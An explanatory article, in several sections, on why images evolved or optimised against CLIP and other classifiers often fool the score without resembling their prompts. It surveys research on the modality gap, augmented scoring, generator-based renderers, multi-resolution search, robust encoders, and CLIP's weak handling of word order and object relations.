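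### Recognisable images from the same method

Some of the evolved images resembled their category, including a strawberry, a bagel and a digital clock. Nguyen and colleagues submitted a selection to a competitive university art show, which accepted them. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, reports that the work also won an award there. Nguyen's team developed the idea into the Innovation Engine, which combines an evolutionary search for variety with a network used to judge which differences between images matter. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) notes that the same team both produced recognisable images and showed how easily evolved images fool a network. Both results came from CPPNs, MAP-Elites and an ImageNet classifier, and a confidence of 99 per cent did not show whether an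 image was recognisable.

Lehman and colleagues extended the Innovation Engine to solid objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so a low confidence from any one angle lowered the overall score. A long run evaluated 2.5 million objects over about three weeks. The results included recognisable goblets, bananas and masks, but also objects made of several copies of the same thing. Repetition had raised confidence in the flat images too. In shorter tests, letting the background colour evolve also raised confidence. The team had expected this because a network might recognise a fish only against blue.

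They then asked 23 people to rank three pictures by how much each resembled a named category. One picture had scored above 0.95 for that category, one had scored about 0.2, and one had scored highly for a different category. Across 20 such questions, the picture from the wrong category never came first overall, so the network's confidence was related to what people see. The task was easier than naming an object unaided, though, because people were given the category and only had to compare evolved objects with each other.

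### The "scream" run

Scores from dual encoders have the same weakness. The images that Fernando and colleagues evolved as individual pixels were adversarial textures, and the team found pixels less effective than any other renderer it used.

Their run for the title "scream" went wrong more gradually. At first the picture grew more like its title. Then the score kept rising while the picture looked, to the team, less like a scream and more abstract. They suspected "pathological overfitting" and afterwards applied a random change of perspective to each picture before scoring it. This is one run, judged by the people who made it, but one would expect the same pattern from a long search. A drawing can resemble a scream only so closely, and near that limit most of the remaining ways to raise the score add nothing to the likeness. The search selects by score alone, so it can't filter these out.

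### One image for ten paintings

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would score higher with each of many texts than the right picture did. Their first texts were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, such as "The Scream" and "Guernica". The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles and between 0.03 and 0.20 with each other's. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18. For Klimt's "The Kiss", the noise outscored all nine other paintings, so low scores were already a poor guide to resemblance.

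The search maximised the lowest of the ten scores, so it could not succeed by matching only a few titles very well. Following gradients from random pixels, it found an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title. An evolution strategy, CMA-ES, reached about 0.33 with most of them. This matched or beat every painting, although it only tied with Velázquez's "Las Meninas" to two decimal places. A third search made limited changes to an existing picture. The result still looked much like the original to a person, but scored between 0.45 and 0.49 with all ten titles.

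The team repeated the experiment with 25 ImageNet categories, comparing one fooling image with the photographs in each category. The evolved image outscored 1,224 of the 1,250 photographs (97.92 per cent), and the image found by gradients outscored all but one. In the other 975 categories, which the search had never used, the evolved image outscored 74 per cent of the photographs on average. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related meanings among the categories. When they made fooling images for half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", most of the unused terms scored nearly as high.

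Related meanings may be only part of the explanation. The fooling image, which was optimised with gradients to match the paintings' titles, scored 0.24 with the caption "Random noise image", which was not one of its targets. The paintings scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with that caption, and the actual noise image scored 0.28. The fooling image had therefore also moved closer to an unrelated text, though much less than to the titles.

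The fault also affected BLIP and SigLIP, two later models designed to improve on CLIP. In both, fooling images made by altering an existing picture scored clearly higher on average than the ImageNet photographs. A version of CLIP with an older type of image network was somewhat less vulnerable, but its fooling images still scored about as high as the photographs.

### The same scores as angles

The inverse cosine turns a CLIP score back into an angle, which is 72.5 degrees for a score of 0.30 and 57.3 degrees for 0.54.

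| Image | CLIP score with the titles | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 | 83° to 80° |
| The painting that belongs to the title | 0.27 to 0.33 | 74° to 71° |
| Evolved fooling image | 0.32 to 0.38 | 71° to 68° |
| Fooling image found by gradients | 0.54 to 0.55 | 57° |

The angle between a correct image and its text is thus much closer to a right angle than to zero. The match is still far from chance, because in 512 dimensions about 95 per cent of random directions lie within 5 degrees of a right angle to any given text. The fooling image is some 15 degrees closer to the text than a typical correct picture. That difference would be modest in three dimensions, but in 512 the directions within 57.3 degrees of a text make up only about one part in $10^{28}$ of those within 72.5 degrees. Images don't spread evenly over all directions, so this ratio is not the probability of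 finding such an image, but it gives an idea of how much unoccupied space lies between an ordinary match and a perfect one.

### The modality gap

Ordinary pictures stay out of that space because of the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to describe it in detail. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and computed the vector between the centre of the images and the centre of the texts:

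$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1. Its length was 0.82, on a sphere where no two points can be more than 2 apart.

The gap exists before training begins. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and different random weights give different cones. Pairs of embeddings from one untrained image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. A dual encoder's two networks therefore start with separate cones. Training is unlikely to merge them, because the contrastive loss rose when Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together. When they trained a model that started with a gap of only 0.04, the gap grew to 0.75.

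Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain mathematically why a gap between images and texts can survive training. The loss is almost zero once each image is clearly nearer to its own text than to any other, even if the images as a group lie some distance from the texts. They show that when training starts from two tight, separate clusters, it first flattens each one along the line between them. If training then matches images and texts one to one, it no longer moves anything along that line, so the gap remains.

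Researchers agree that the modality gap exists but still disagree about its cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even in a simulation designed to remove the earlier suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and training data in which images and texts carry different information. Mager and colleagues still describe the gap as pronounced in CLIP-like models.

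The gap limits the scores of ordinary pictures. Chowers and colleagues show that it tends to lie at right angles to the differences within each set. If it does so exactly, Pythagoras' theorem splits the distance between an image $u$ and a text $v$ into two parts:

$$\cos(u,v) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \lVert u'-v'\rVert^2\right) .$$

Here $u'$ and $v'$ are the positions of the image and the text relative to the centres of their own sets. Even if the content matched perfectly, so that $u' = v'$, a gap of 0.82 would limit the score to 0.66. Real pairs average about 0.30 because their content never matches perfectly.

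Freiberger and colleagues argue that this limit applies only to images like those on which CLIP was trained. A search can generate any image, including ones whose embeddings lie outside the region of ordinary pictures, and some of those may be closer to the text than any ordinary picture can be. Their altered picture fits this account. It looked much like the original, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings was only 0.29. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between embeddings of different photographs in a CLIP image network. If the two versions of CLIP are comparable, the alteration moved the picture's embedding further from the original than the embeddings of two different photographs are from each other on average.

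The narrowness of the text region helps to explain how one image can fit ten titles. Suppose $n$ texts all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another. The direction through the middle of them then has a cosine with each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}} .$$

If the texts were at right angles ($\rho = 0$), an image equally close to ten of them could score at most 0.32 with each, and an image equally close to 100 could score at most 0.10. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between captions. With $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 0.74 for ten texts and 0.71 for 100. An image close to the text region can therefore score well with many captions at once, and adding more captions lowers its score only slightly. Consistent with this, Freiberger and colleagues found that the average score changed only slightly when they increased the number of ImageNet categories from 25 to 100.

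### What happened when the gap was narrowed

If the gap makes fooling images possible, narrowing it should weaken them. Freiberger and colleagues tested this with a method from Liang and colleagues, which moves every image embedding and every text embedding towards the other set:

$$u_i' = u_i - \lambda\Delta, \qquad v_i' = v_i + \lambda\Delta .$$

They chose $\lambda = 0.25$, which roughly halves the gap, because CLIP still classified photographs about as well as before at that value. The existing fooling images lost almost all their effect. The share of photographs that the evolved image outscored fell from 97.92 to 1.28 per cent, and the share for the image found by gradients fell from 99.92 to 3.2 per cent.

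The team then searched again with the shifted embeddings. The new evolved image outscored 38.64 per cent of the photographs, and the new gradient image outscored 63.2 per cent. These higher figures are the more relevant ones for anyone using CLIP as a fitness function, because an evolutionary search always adapts to the scorer it is given. The collapse in the old images' scores mostly shows that those images depended on the exact position of the embeddings.

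Narrowing the modality gap made fooling images harder to find, so the gap probably contributes to them. Half of the gap remained, which may account for some of the recovery. But the gap can't be the only cause, because evolution also fooled AlexNet, which had no text embeddings and hence no modality gap. The formula above also suggests that the gap isn't the only cause. A score of 0.54 is below the limit of 0.66, so an image could in principle reach it without crossing the gap if its content matched the texts unusually well by CLIP's measure.

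Researchers also disagree about whether to narrow the gap. Liang and colleagues doubted that it should be narrowed. When they widened it from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP assigned fewer offensive labels to photographs of people, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training sometimes reduced performance. Chowers and colleagues report that moving one set towards the centre of the other left accuracy unchanged in many models and made their answers less sensitive to random noise and rephrased captions. A search is a harder test than random noise, because it looks for the changes that raise the score most.

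### Stronger searches and narrower renderers

How high an image scores depends heavily on the strength of the search. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved pixels directly, AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.59 per cent. When they followed gradients in the same pixels, the same network reached 99.99 per cent on images that were still mostly unrecognisable. Evolution scored lower because it was too weak to find such images when it had to set nearly 200,000 independent numbers, so its low score does not show that AlexNet was hard to fool.

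The renderer can hide the fault in a similar way. Tian and Ha's 50 triangles cannot produce fine static, so a search with them will not find an adversarial texture made of it, even though CLIP would give that texture a high score. Someone who had seen only the triangle pictures might overestimate CLIP's judgement until they switched to a more flexible renderer.

Restricting the renderer does not always help, however. A CPPN is far more restricted than free pixels, but it made AlexNet easier to fool because the bold, repeated motifs that raised the network's confidence were the patterns it drew most easily. A restricted renderer helps only if it has difficulty drawing the patterns that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

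Freiberger and colleagues evolved their image without gradients and in a narrower space than that of all possible pixel values. CMA-ES searched 7,056 numbers, which the decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into the picture's 338,688 colour values. It tested over half a million candidates and reached a score of about 0.33, whereas optimising the pixels with gradients reached 0.54 in 1,000 steps. The team suggests that both the narrower space and the lack of gradients held evolution back, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The lower score is little reassurance for evolutionary artists, because 0.33 was already enough to compete with the real paintings.

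### Clear pictures with impossible scores

More recent work has raised the scores further while keeping the picture recognisable. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a picture of sunflowers and used gradients to raise its score with the same ten titles, adding one term to keep the ten scores similar and another to keep the pixel values within a normal range. The result was about as clear as the original and scored nearly 0.66 on average. With "Mona Lisa" it reached 0.709, an angle of 45 degrees, whereas the painting itself scores 0.32. A viewer would recognise something in such an image, but not what the text describes, so checking that it looks like a proper picture would not reveal the problem.

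The high scores depended heavily on colour. When Chen and colleagues converted images to greyscale, the scores of their own images fell by 63.2 per cent on average, while those of otherwise unaltered images fell by only 8.5 per cent. They suspect that CLIP relies on colour to match images with text, and relies less on shape and texture, which survive the conversion. They used this difference to build a detector that flags images whose scores drop sharply in greyscale, and it was right 91 per cent of the time. Freiberger and colleagues had earlier trained a network that detected traces of one of their own methods with 99.01 per cent accuracy.

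Each team tested its detector on images made by its own method, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not work on images made by other methods. Using it in a fitness function would also be a harder test, because selection would favour any image that kept its score in greyscale, including adversarial textures that don't depend on colour. Chen and colleagues argue that an image can't easily score very high and keep that score without colour, but they didn't test images optimised to get past the detector.

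## What keeps the search on pictures people can recognise?

A detector like Chen and colleagues' can flag a fooling image only after a search has produced it. People who use CLIP as a fitness function have mostly tried to stop the search from producing such images, by changing how the program computes the score, limiting what the renderer can draw, changing how the search moves, or retraining the encoder.

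### Scoring altered copies

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, met the problem inside BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. They started from a latent vector whose image was a dog and raised the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. They then replaced the CLIP score with one they called AugCLIP:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid I)}\big[\,s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I')\,\big] .$$

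Here $T$ is the text, $I$ the image and $I'$ a randomly altered copy of it. The distribution $\pi$ covers changes of colour, position and size, and blanked-out patches. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such copies, which a program estimates from a sample. From the same starting point, the search with AugCLIP turned the dog into a white cat. It also raised the plain CLIP score by about as much as the first search had.

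A pattern that depends on exact pixels scores poorly under this average. In the simplest attack on CLIP, a program moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. If $g_k$ is the gradient for pixel value $k$, the gain is roughly $\epsilon\sum_k |g_k|$, a sum with no negative terms. Shifting the picture by a few pixels pairs each change with a different gradient. If the signs agree only by chance, most of the terms cancel. For $N$ independent gradients of equal size, the gain shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 388 for the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture. Real gradients are not independent, so the actual reduction is smaller. The score of a drawn cat falls much less, because the cat still has ears and whiskers after a shift, and CLIP learned from photographs with many different framings and colours.

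Take invented scores for a texture and a plain drawing of a cat:

| Copy | Texture | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Shifted | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Recoloured | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Shrunk | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| With a patch blanked out | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The texture would easily win a tournament scored on the unaltered copy alone, but it loses when the scores for all five copies are averaged. To tie without improving on the other four, it would need 0.90 on the unaltered copy, far above the 0.709 that Chen and colleagues reached with "Mona Lisa".

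Liu and colleagues also tested their images with a model trained separately from CLIP. For each image, they gave the model 100 captions, one correct and 99 unrelated, and counted how often it chose the correct one. With CLIP, images from BigSleep, an earlier program that used CLIP to search BigGAN, scored 91.9 per cent, against 82.8 for real photographs. With the separate model, BigSleep's score fell to 28.8 per cent, against 68.6 for the photographs. *FuseDream*'s images scored 98.5 per cent with CLIP and 66.1 with the separate model. The improvement can't all be attributed to augmentation, because *FuseDream* also chose its starting points from 10,000 random images. CLIP still matched *FuseDream*'s images to their captions more often than it did real photographs, so the images were probably still partly fitted to CLIP.

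The extra copies add a lot of computation to an evolutionary search. Scoring 32 copies of both pictures in each of 100,000 tournaments takes 6.4 million evaluations. With few copies, though, the score depends heavily on chance. Suppose that a picture's score varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that two candidates' true average scores differ by 0.005. If the program draws separate copies for each candidate, the weaker one wins about 35 per cent of the time with five copies and 16 per cent with 32. Applying the same alterations to both candidates would remove some of this noise.

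The method also depends on which alterations the programmer includes. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) explains that a tilted or recoloured bird is still a bird, so it should still score well. But a texture that repeats across the whole canvas also keeps its score when the program shifts or crops it, and the images that fooled AlexNet were full of repeated motifs. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) found that altered copies made their pictures more coherent but often left patches of unwanted texture. Rotating and stretching the copies reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changing the perspective made the geometry more consistent, and adding noise separated the subject from its background.

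### Renderers that know what pictures look like

Nguyen and colleagues traced fooling images to the classifier never learning $p(x)$, the probability that a picture $x$ occurs at all. The CLIP score also lacks this term, but a renderer can supply it. If the renderer cannot draw static, static effectively has a probability of zero, however highly CLIP scores it.

Crowson and colleagues used VQGAN, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It describes an image as a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned "codebook". A decoder then turns the grid back into a picture. The search therefore assembles a picture from pieces that the network learned from real images. The method follows gradients through CLIP and the decoder for 400 steps and minimises

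$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} z_i^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ measures the distance between the embeddings of the picture and the text, the $z_i$ are the $N$ numbers in the grid, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was their answer to the leftover patches of texture. It pushes entries that carry little information towards zero, and mathematically it has the same form as $-\log p(z)$ for a bell curve centred on zero. In other words, it is another small piece of knowledge about which pictures are likely.

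People could recognise the subjects of VQGAN-CLIP's images. Crowson and colleagues asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well images matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP's images averaged 4.6, and those of the best rival, a released version of OpenAI's GLIDE, averaged 3.3, even though each rival's image was the best of five. However, Crowson's team chose the prompts, and the raters had read them.

Simple shapes supply much less knowledge. In Tian and Ha's system, the 10 per cent cap on opacity lets one triangle move a pixel only a tenth of the way towards the triangle's colour. After $k$ overlapping triangles of the same colour at that opacity, a share $0.9^k$ of what lay behind them still shows through. It takes seven triangles to cover more than half of the background and 22 to cover 90 per cent. A picture made of 50 triangles therefore has room for about two nearly solid areas, but not for the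 thousands of sharp little contrasts that make up fine static. This limit gives the search no information about what a tiger or a castle looks like.

A trained generator is also limited by its training pictures. When Liu and colleagues asked for "a dog near a boat", BigGAN produced a boat with a dog-like sail, and for "An elephant on top of a roof" it produced an unclear elephant with no trunk. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, which categorises each photograph by its main subject, and it handles unusual combinations badly. The team had to generate two images and merge them. A generator can also still produce fooling images. The dog that CLIP mistook for a cat came from BigGAN, and Freiberger and colleagues evolved their fooling image through Stable Diffusion's decoder.

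### Optimising at several resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained natural-looking pictures from CLIP without a generator. They wrote the picture as a sum of components of different sizes:

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big) .$$

The component $P_1$ is a single coloured pixel, $P_2$ is a 2 by 2 picture, and so on up to $P_{224}$. The program enlarges them all to 224 by 224 and adds them up, and the $\tanh$ function keeps the result within the range of valid colours. The program then adjusts all the components together, following gradients for 100 steps. The score is an average over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the picture, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added.

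This arrangement can still produce any picture that a search over single pixels could reach, because $P_{224}$ alone can produce them all. If the program uses every size, it adjusts 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the picture contains. However, the arrangement changes how fast the search moves in different directions. Each cell of the 7 by 7 component covers a block of 32 by 32, or 1,024, pixels. With the simplest kind of enlargement, the cell's gradient is the sum of the gradients of those pixels. If brightening any of them would raise the score equally, the block brightens 1,024 times as fast through this component as through $P_{224}$. If half should become brighter and half darker by equal amounts, the sum is zero and the cell does not change. Broad shapes therefore form early, while fine patterns build up slowly through the small-scale components.

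Fort and Whitaker compared three versions. Optimising the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern, adding altered copies and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the components gave a natural-looking image. They also measured how the image's contrast was spread over coarse and fine detail. In natural images, power falls with the square of the spatial frequency, so detail twice as fine has a quarter of the power, and their image followed this rule closely. The match confirms that the image is free of static, but it is weak evidence of a recognisable subject, since cloudy random noise can follow the same rule. Most of the other evidence is sample pictures, including volcanoes, a winter night in Cambridge and recognisable national flags. Fort and Whitaker report that quality varies between runs and prompts, that some CLIP models worked badly for no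 obvious reason, and that they have no full theory of why the method works.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) applied the same technique to Gemma 3, targeting its internal representations of more than 100 words and short phrases instead of a CLIP score, and used a separate model, GPT-5, to identify what the pictures showed. When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image", GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and 70 per cent of the seasons in pictures made from Gemma's first layer. Guessing among the four seasons would be right 25 per cent of the time. Without the category hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Wybitul and colleagues note that recognition by another model is a weaker test than recognition by people.

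### Is the fault in the score or in the search?

Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial patterns may come from optimisation that ignores the structure of natural images, rather than from a basic limitation of models like CLIP. They argue that the images whose embeddings match a given text include both meaningful pictures and noise, and that the search determines which kind turns up. Their results partly support this. With the same CLIP models and the same kind of prompt, one search finds a texture and another finds a volcano, so CLIP must have learned a good deal about how a volcano looks.

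The score still doesn't separate recognisable pictures from fooling images. Freiberger and colleagues' fooling image far outscored the real paintings, and a search that always found the highest score would end on such an image. The multi-resolution search avoids this because it reaches recognisable pictures first and stops before it has exhausted the ways to raise the score. This flaw in the score means that a weaker search can give better pictures than a stronger one, which reaches fooling images sooner.

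Fort and Whitaker tested the use of several resolutions only with gradients, but it should also work with evolution. A program could mutate an image's coarse components as well as its fine ones. The pixels in a large patch of colour would then change together, and selection could act on whole shapes.

### Encoders trained to resist small changes

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, changed the scorer and kept the search simple. They used adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly looks for the small change to an image that disturbs the network most, and then adjusts the network to resist it. One of their two methods minimises, over the photographs $x$ in ImageNet,

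$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \big\lVert \phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\phi_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original image network, $\phi$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is a change that moves no colour value by more than 4 of its 255 steps. The new network must give the altered photograph the same embedding that the original network gave the unaltered one. CLIP's text network is unchanged, so it still works with the new image network. The other method trains the image network to match each altered photograph with its ImageNet category name.

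Croce and colleagues started from grey pictures with faint noise and followed gradients to match them to a text prompt, without using altered copies or a generator. The ordinary CLIP model gave mostly noise, while the retrained models gave clearly recognisable features of the prompt, including famous paintings and public figures. When the team added 32 altered copies, the ordinary model also gave meaningful pictures, but the retrained models' pictures were better and had much less fine-grained noise. Retraining and altered copies therefore seem to work together.

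A further experiment measured the difference using 100 photographs. For each one, the team searched for a new picture with the same embedding, then used other networks to compare it with the photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 according to CLIP itself, but only 0.07 according to DINO, a network trained on images without text. Pictures made with the network from the first training method reached 0.43 with DINO. Their score with ordinary CLIP was 0.70, well below its near-perfect score for noise.

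Adversarial training also brought the score closer to human judgement on unaltered images. In a test called NIGHTS, people see a reference image and choose which of two others is more like it. One ordinary CLIP model agreed with their choice 87.2 per cent of the time, and its two retrained versions agreed 90.6 and 92.3 per cent of the time. When an attacker could make small changes to the reference image, agreement fell to zero for the ordinary model and to 74.3 and 81.9 per cent for the retrained ones. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people, and they cite earlier work in which robust networks relied more on shape and less on texture.

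However, retraining made the models worse at recognising subjects by name. The same model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.8 per cent to 62.6 and 67.1 in its two retrained versions, and its average over 13 other collections fell from 71.6 to 60.2 and 56.2. The retrained models may therefore suit a search that compares images with each other better than one that has to tell many prompts apart. They also learned to resist only small changes to photographs, whereas an evolutionary search can change every pixel by any amount and often starts from shapes that look nothing like a photograph. The pictures grown from grey are an encouraging sign that the benefit extends beyond such small changes, but the team used gradients for a limited number of steps and left guiding image generators to future work.

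### Harder to exploit, or closer to the goal

The idea of using several resolutions came from an attempt to build a classifier that attackers could not fool. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) note that ordinary tests can check whether a model agrees with people in most cases, but checking whether it agrees in all cases takes an active search for disagreements. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. An evolutionary search puts this kind of pressure on the score it optimises.

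Their classifier looked at each image in four resolutions and combined the predictions of several of its layers. They reported that, under attack, it still classified about 72 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, adapted the attacks to the defence, and accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. Much of the apparent strength came from gradient masking, in which the randomness and the way of combining predictions hid the gradients that the standard attacks needed but did not remove the fooling images. This is a concern for anyone who evolves pictures, because evolution does not need gradients and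 could still find those images.

An earlier version of that evaluation let the attacks change images far more than the rules allowed. Fort replied to it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), adding that attacks within the limit often changed what people saw too. When that happens, the classifier has responded to a real change in the picture, so counting it as fooled understates how well it agrees with people.

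Even a score that no search could exploit might measure the wrong thing. Croce and colleagues' first training method uses CLIP's own embedding of the unaltered photograph as its target, so wherever CLIP misjudges an ordinary picture, the new network learns to make the same mistake, even under attack. The gain on NIGHTS shows that robustness can sometimes bring a score closer to human judgement, but the training is not aimed at what a particular person wants from a picture. A tower with floating pieces can be recognisable, and altered copies, a good generator or a robust encoder would not make it stand up.

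Fort and Whitaker's search tended to produce pictures containing the written name of the subject, because CLIP scores a written word as if it were the thing it names. A written word survives small shifts and added noise, and people can read it easily, so they had to correct this error by hand. They added the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, which lowered the score of images containing text. They used another negative phrase, "multiple exposure", against pictures stacked on top of each other.

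## What can the score misread in a recognisable picture?

Unlike adversarial textures, the written names in Fort and Whitaker's pictures were readable to anyone, but a person who asks for a volcano wants to see a volcano rather than the word. Using altered copies and better renderers does little to prevent such errors, because the picture does contain something that CLIP associates with the prompt.

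Given the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere, no people", a search could return a sheet of paper with those words on it, a blue cube on a red sphere, a cube under the sphere, three cubes instead of one, or the right arrangement with a crowd around it. A person would reject all five at a glance, but CLIP may score any of them as highly as the correct picture, and may well score the one with the crowd higher.

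### Words in place of things

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes a program that makes drawings from coloured curves. It scatters the curves at random over a white canvas, then follows gradients to adjust their position, thickness and colour until the drawing scores well with CLIP. In the paper's comparison with other methods, each drawing used 256 curves and took 250 steps, and at every step the program scored eight randomly tilted and cropped copies of the drawing.

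The drawings were recognisable, and some contained writing. "Yeti taking a selfie" had letters resembling "Yeti" in the top right corner. "Third Eye" had both words scattered across it, and "Hashtag" repeated "hashtag" many times. Frans and colleagues then penalised drawings for resembling the phrase "Words and text", giving the penalty 0.3 times the weight of the main prompt. The new drawing for "Hashtag" had fewer words and a set of faces like those on social media.

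Other research from 2021 suggests why writing works. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* recounts that Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of its name. As a result, CLIP can mislabel an object as the word written on it. Recognising text probably helped CLIP in training, since captions on the web often repeat the words on a book cover or shop sign.

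How often a search exploits this depends on the renderer. A few curves are enough to write "cube", but the letters would be hard to form with Tian and Ha's 50 faint triangles.

CLIPDraw also tended to combine different associations of the words in a prompt. For "Fast Food", it drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. The words closest to that drawing in CLIP's embedding space included both "hamburger" and "jogging". For "a painting of a starry night sky", it drew a painted sky that contained a canvas and a painter. Each addition fits some word in the prompt, though people wouldn't normally read the whole prompt that way.

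### One vector for a whole sentence

CLIP reduces the whole prompt to a single vector, and no step of the scoring checks that "red" belongs to the cube. The worst case is easy to work out. Suppose that the text's embedding were just the sum of one direction for each concept it mentions, a simplification that Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, use in part of their analysis:

$$t = e_{\text{red}} + e_{\text{cube}} + e_{\text{blue}} + e_{\text{sphere}} + e_{\text{people}} .$$

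A sum is the same in any order, so "a blue cube on a red sphere, no people" would have the same embedding. Suppose also that a picture's embedding is the sum of the concepts visible in it, and that all these directions are at right angles. The scores are then as follows:

| Picture | Concepts present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube on a blue sphere, nobody there | red, cube, blue, sphere | 0.89 |
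| Blue cube on a red sphere | red, cube, blue, sphere | 0.89 |
| Red cube under a blue sphere | red, cube, blue, sphere | 0.89 |
| Three red cubes on a blue sphere | red, cube, blue, sphere | 0.89 |
| Red cube on a blue sphere, with a crowd | all five | 1.00 |
| Red cube alone | red, cube | 0.63 |

The last picture, which is missing the sphere, gets a lower score. The first four score too close together to tell apart, and the picture with the crowd scores higher than the correct one.

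Real embeddings hold more information than such a sum, but training does little to make CLIP record how the words fit together. If "a red cube on a blue sphere" is the only caption in a training batch that mentions a cube and a sphere, CLIP can match it to its photograph from those words alone. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained "a blue cube on a red sphere". Some researchers therefore add such captions to the batch.

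Others doubt that better training would be enough. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out geometric conditions that an embedding space must meet to respect meaning. For example, if two images pair the same objects and colours differently, their embeddings must point in different directions, and if two images show the same objects in different positions, their embeddings must differ. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper concludes that no space of CLIP's kind can represent both basic content and negation.

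### Tests of position, pairing and word order

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested how well models judge position, using 412 pictures that each show only two household objects. One object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other, and the model has to choose the correct relation from these four. People get every question right. Five sizes of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, scored between 26.0 and 30.6 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

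Guessing on 412 questions would get between 21 and 29 per cent right about 95 times in 100. Only one of the five models scored above that range, and it was one of the two smallest. For the cube and the sphere, the word "on" may therefore have almost no influence on which pictures survive. In that case, the search will settle on whichever arrangement the renderer produces most easily. CLIPDraw had the same trouble with position. Frans and colleagues mention that it was hard to move a sailboat to the other side of the picture.

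*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* summarises a test by Yamada and colleagues (2022) of whether CLIP pairs colours with the right objects. They gave CLIP a picture of a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant and asked it to complete a sentence about the colour of the lemon. CLIP scored "purple" higher than "yellow". The sentence doesn't mention the eggplant, but "purple" is so strongly associated with eggplants that the word accounts for the second object as well. The researchers also found that shuffling the words of a sentence barely changed its CLIP score.

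Other dual encoders and related models also have trouble with relations and word order. *SQuID* (2026) cites tests in which some models performed at or below chance. In one example, BLIP scored "the grass is eating the horse" above "the horse is eating the grass".

These tests all supply the wrong answer and check whether the model accepts it, but a search can also find the wrong answer by itself. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to match "A big dog chasing a small kitten". The resulting picture had every ingredient of the prompt but attached the sizes to the wrong animals, showing a big kitten chasing a small dog. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem.

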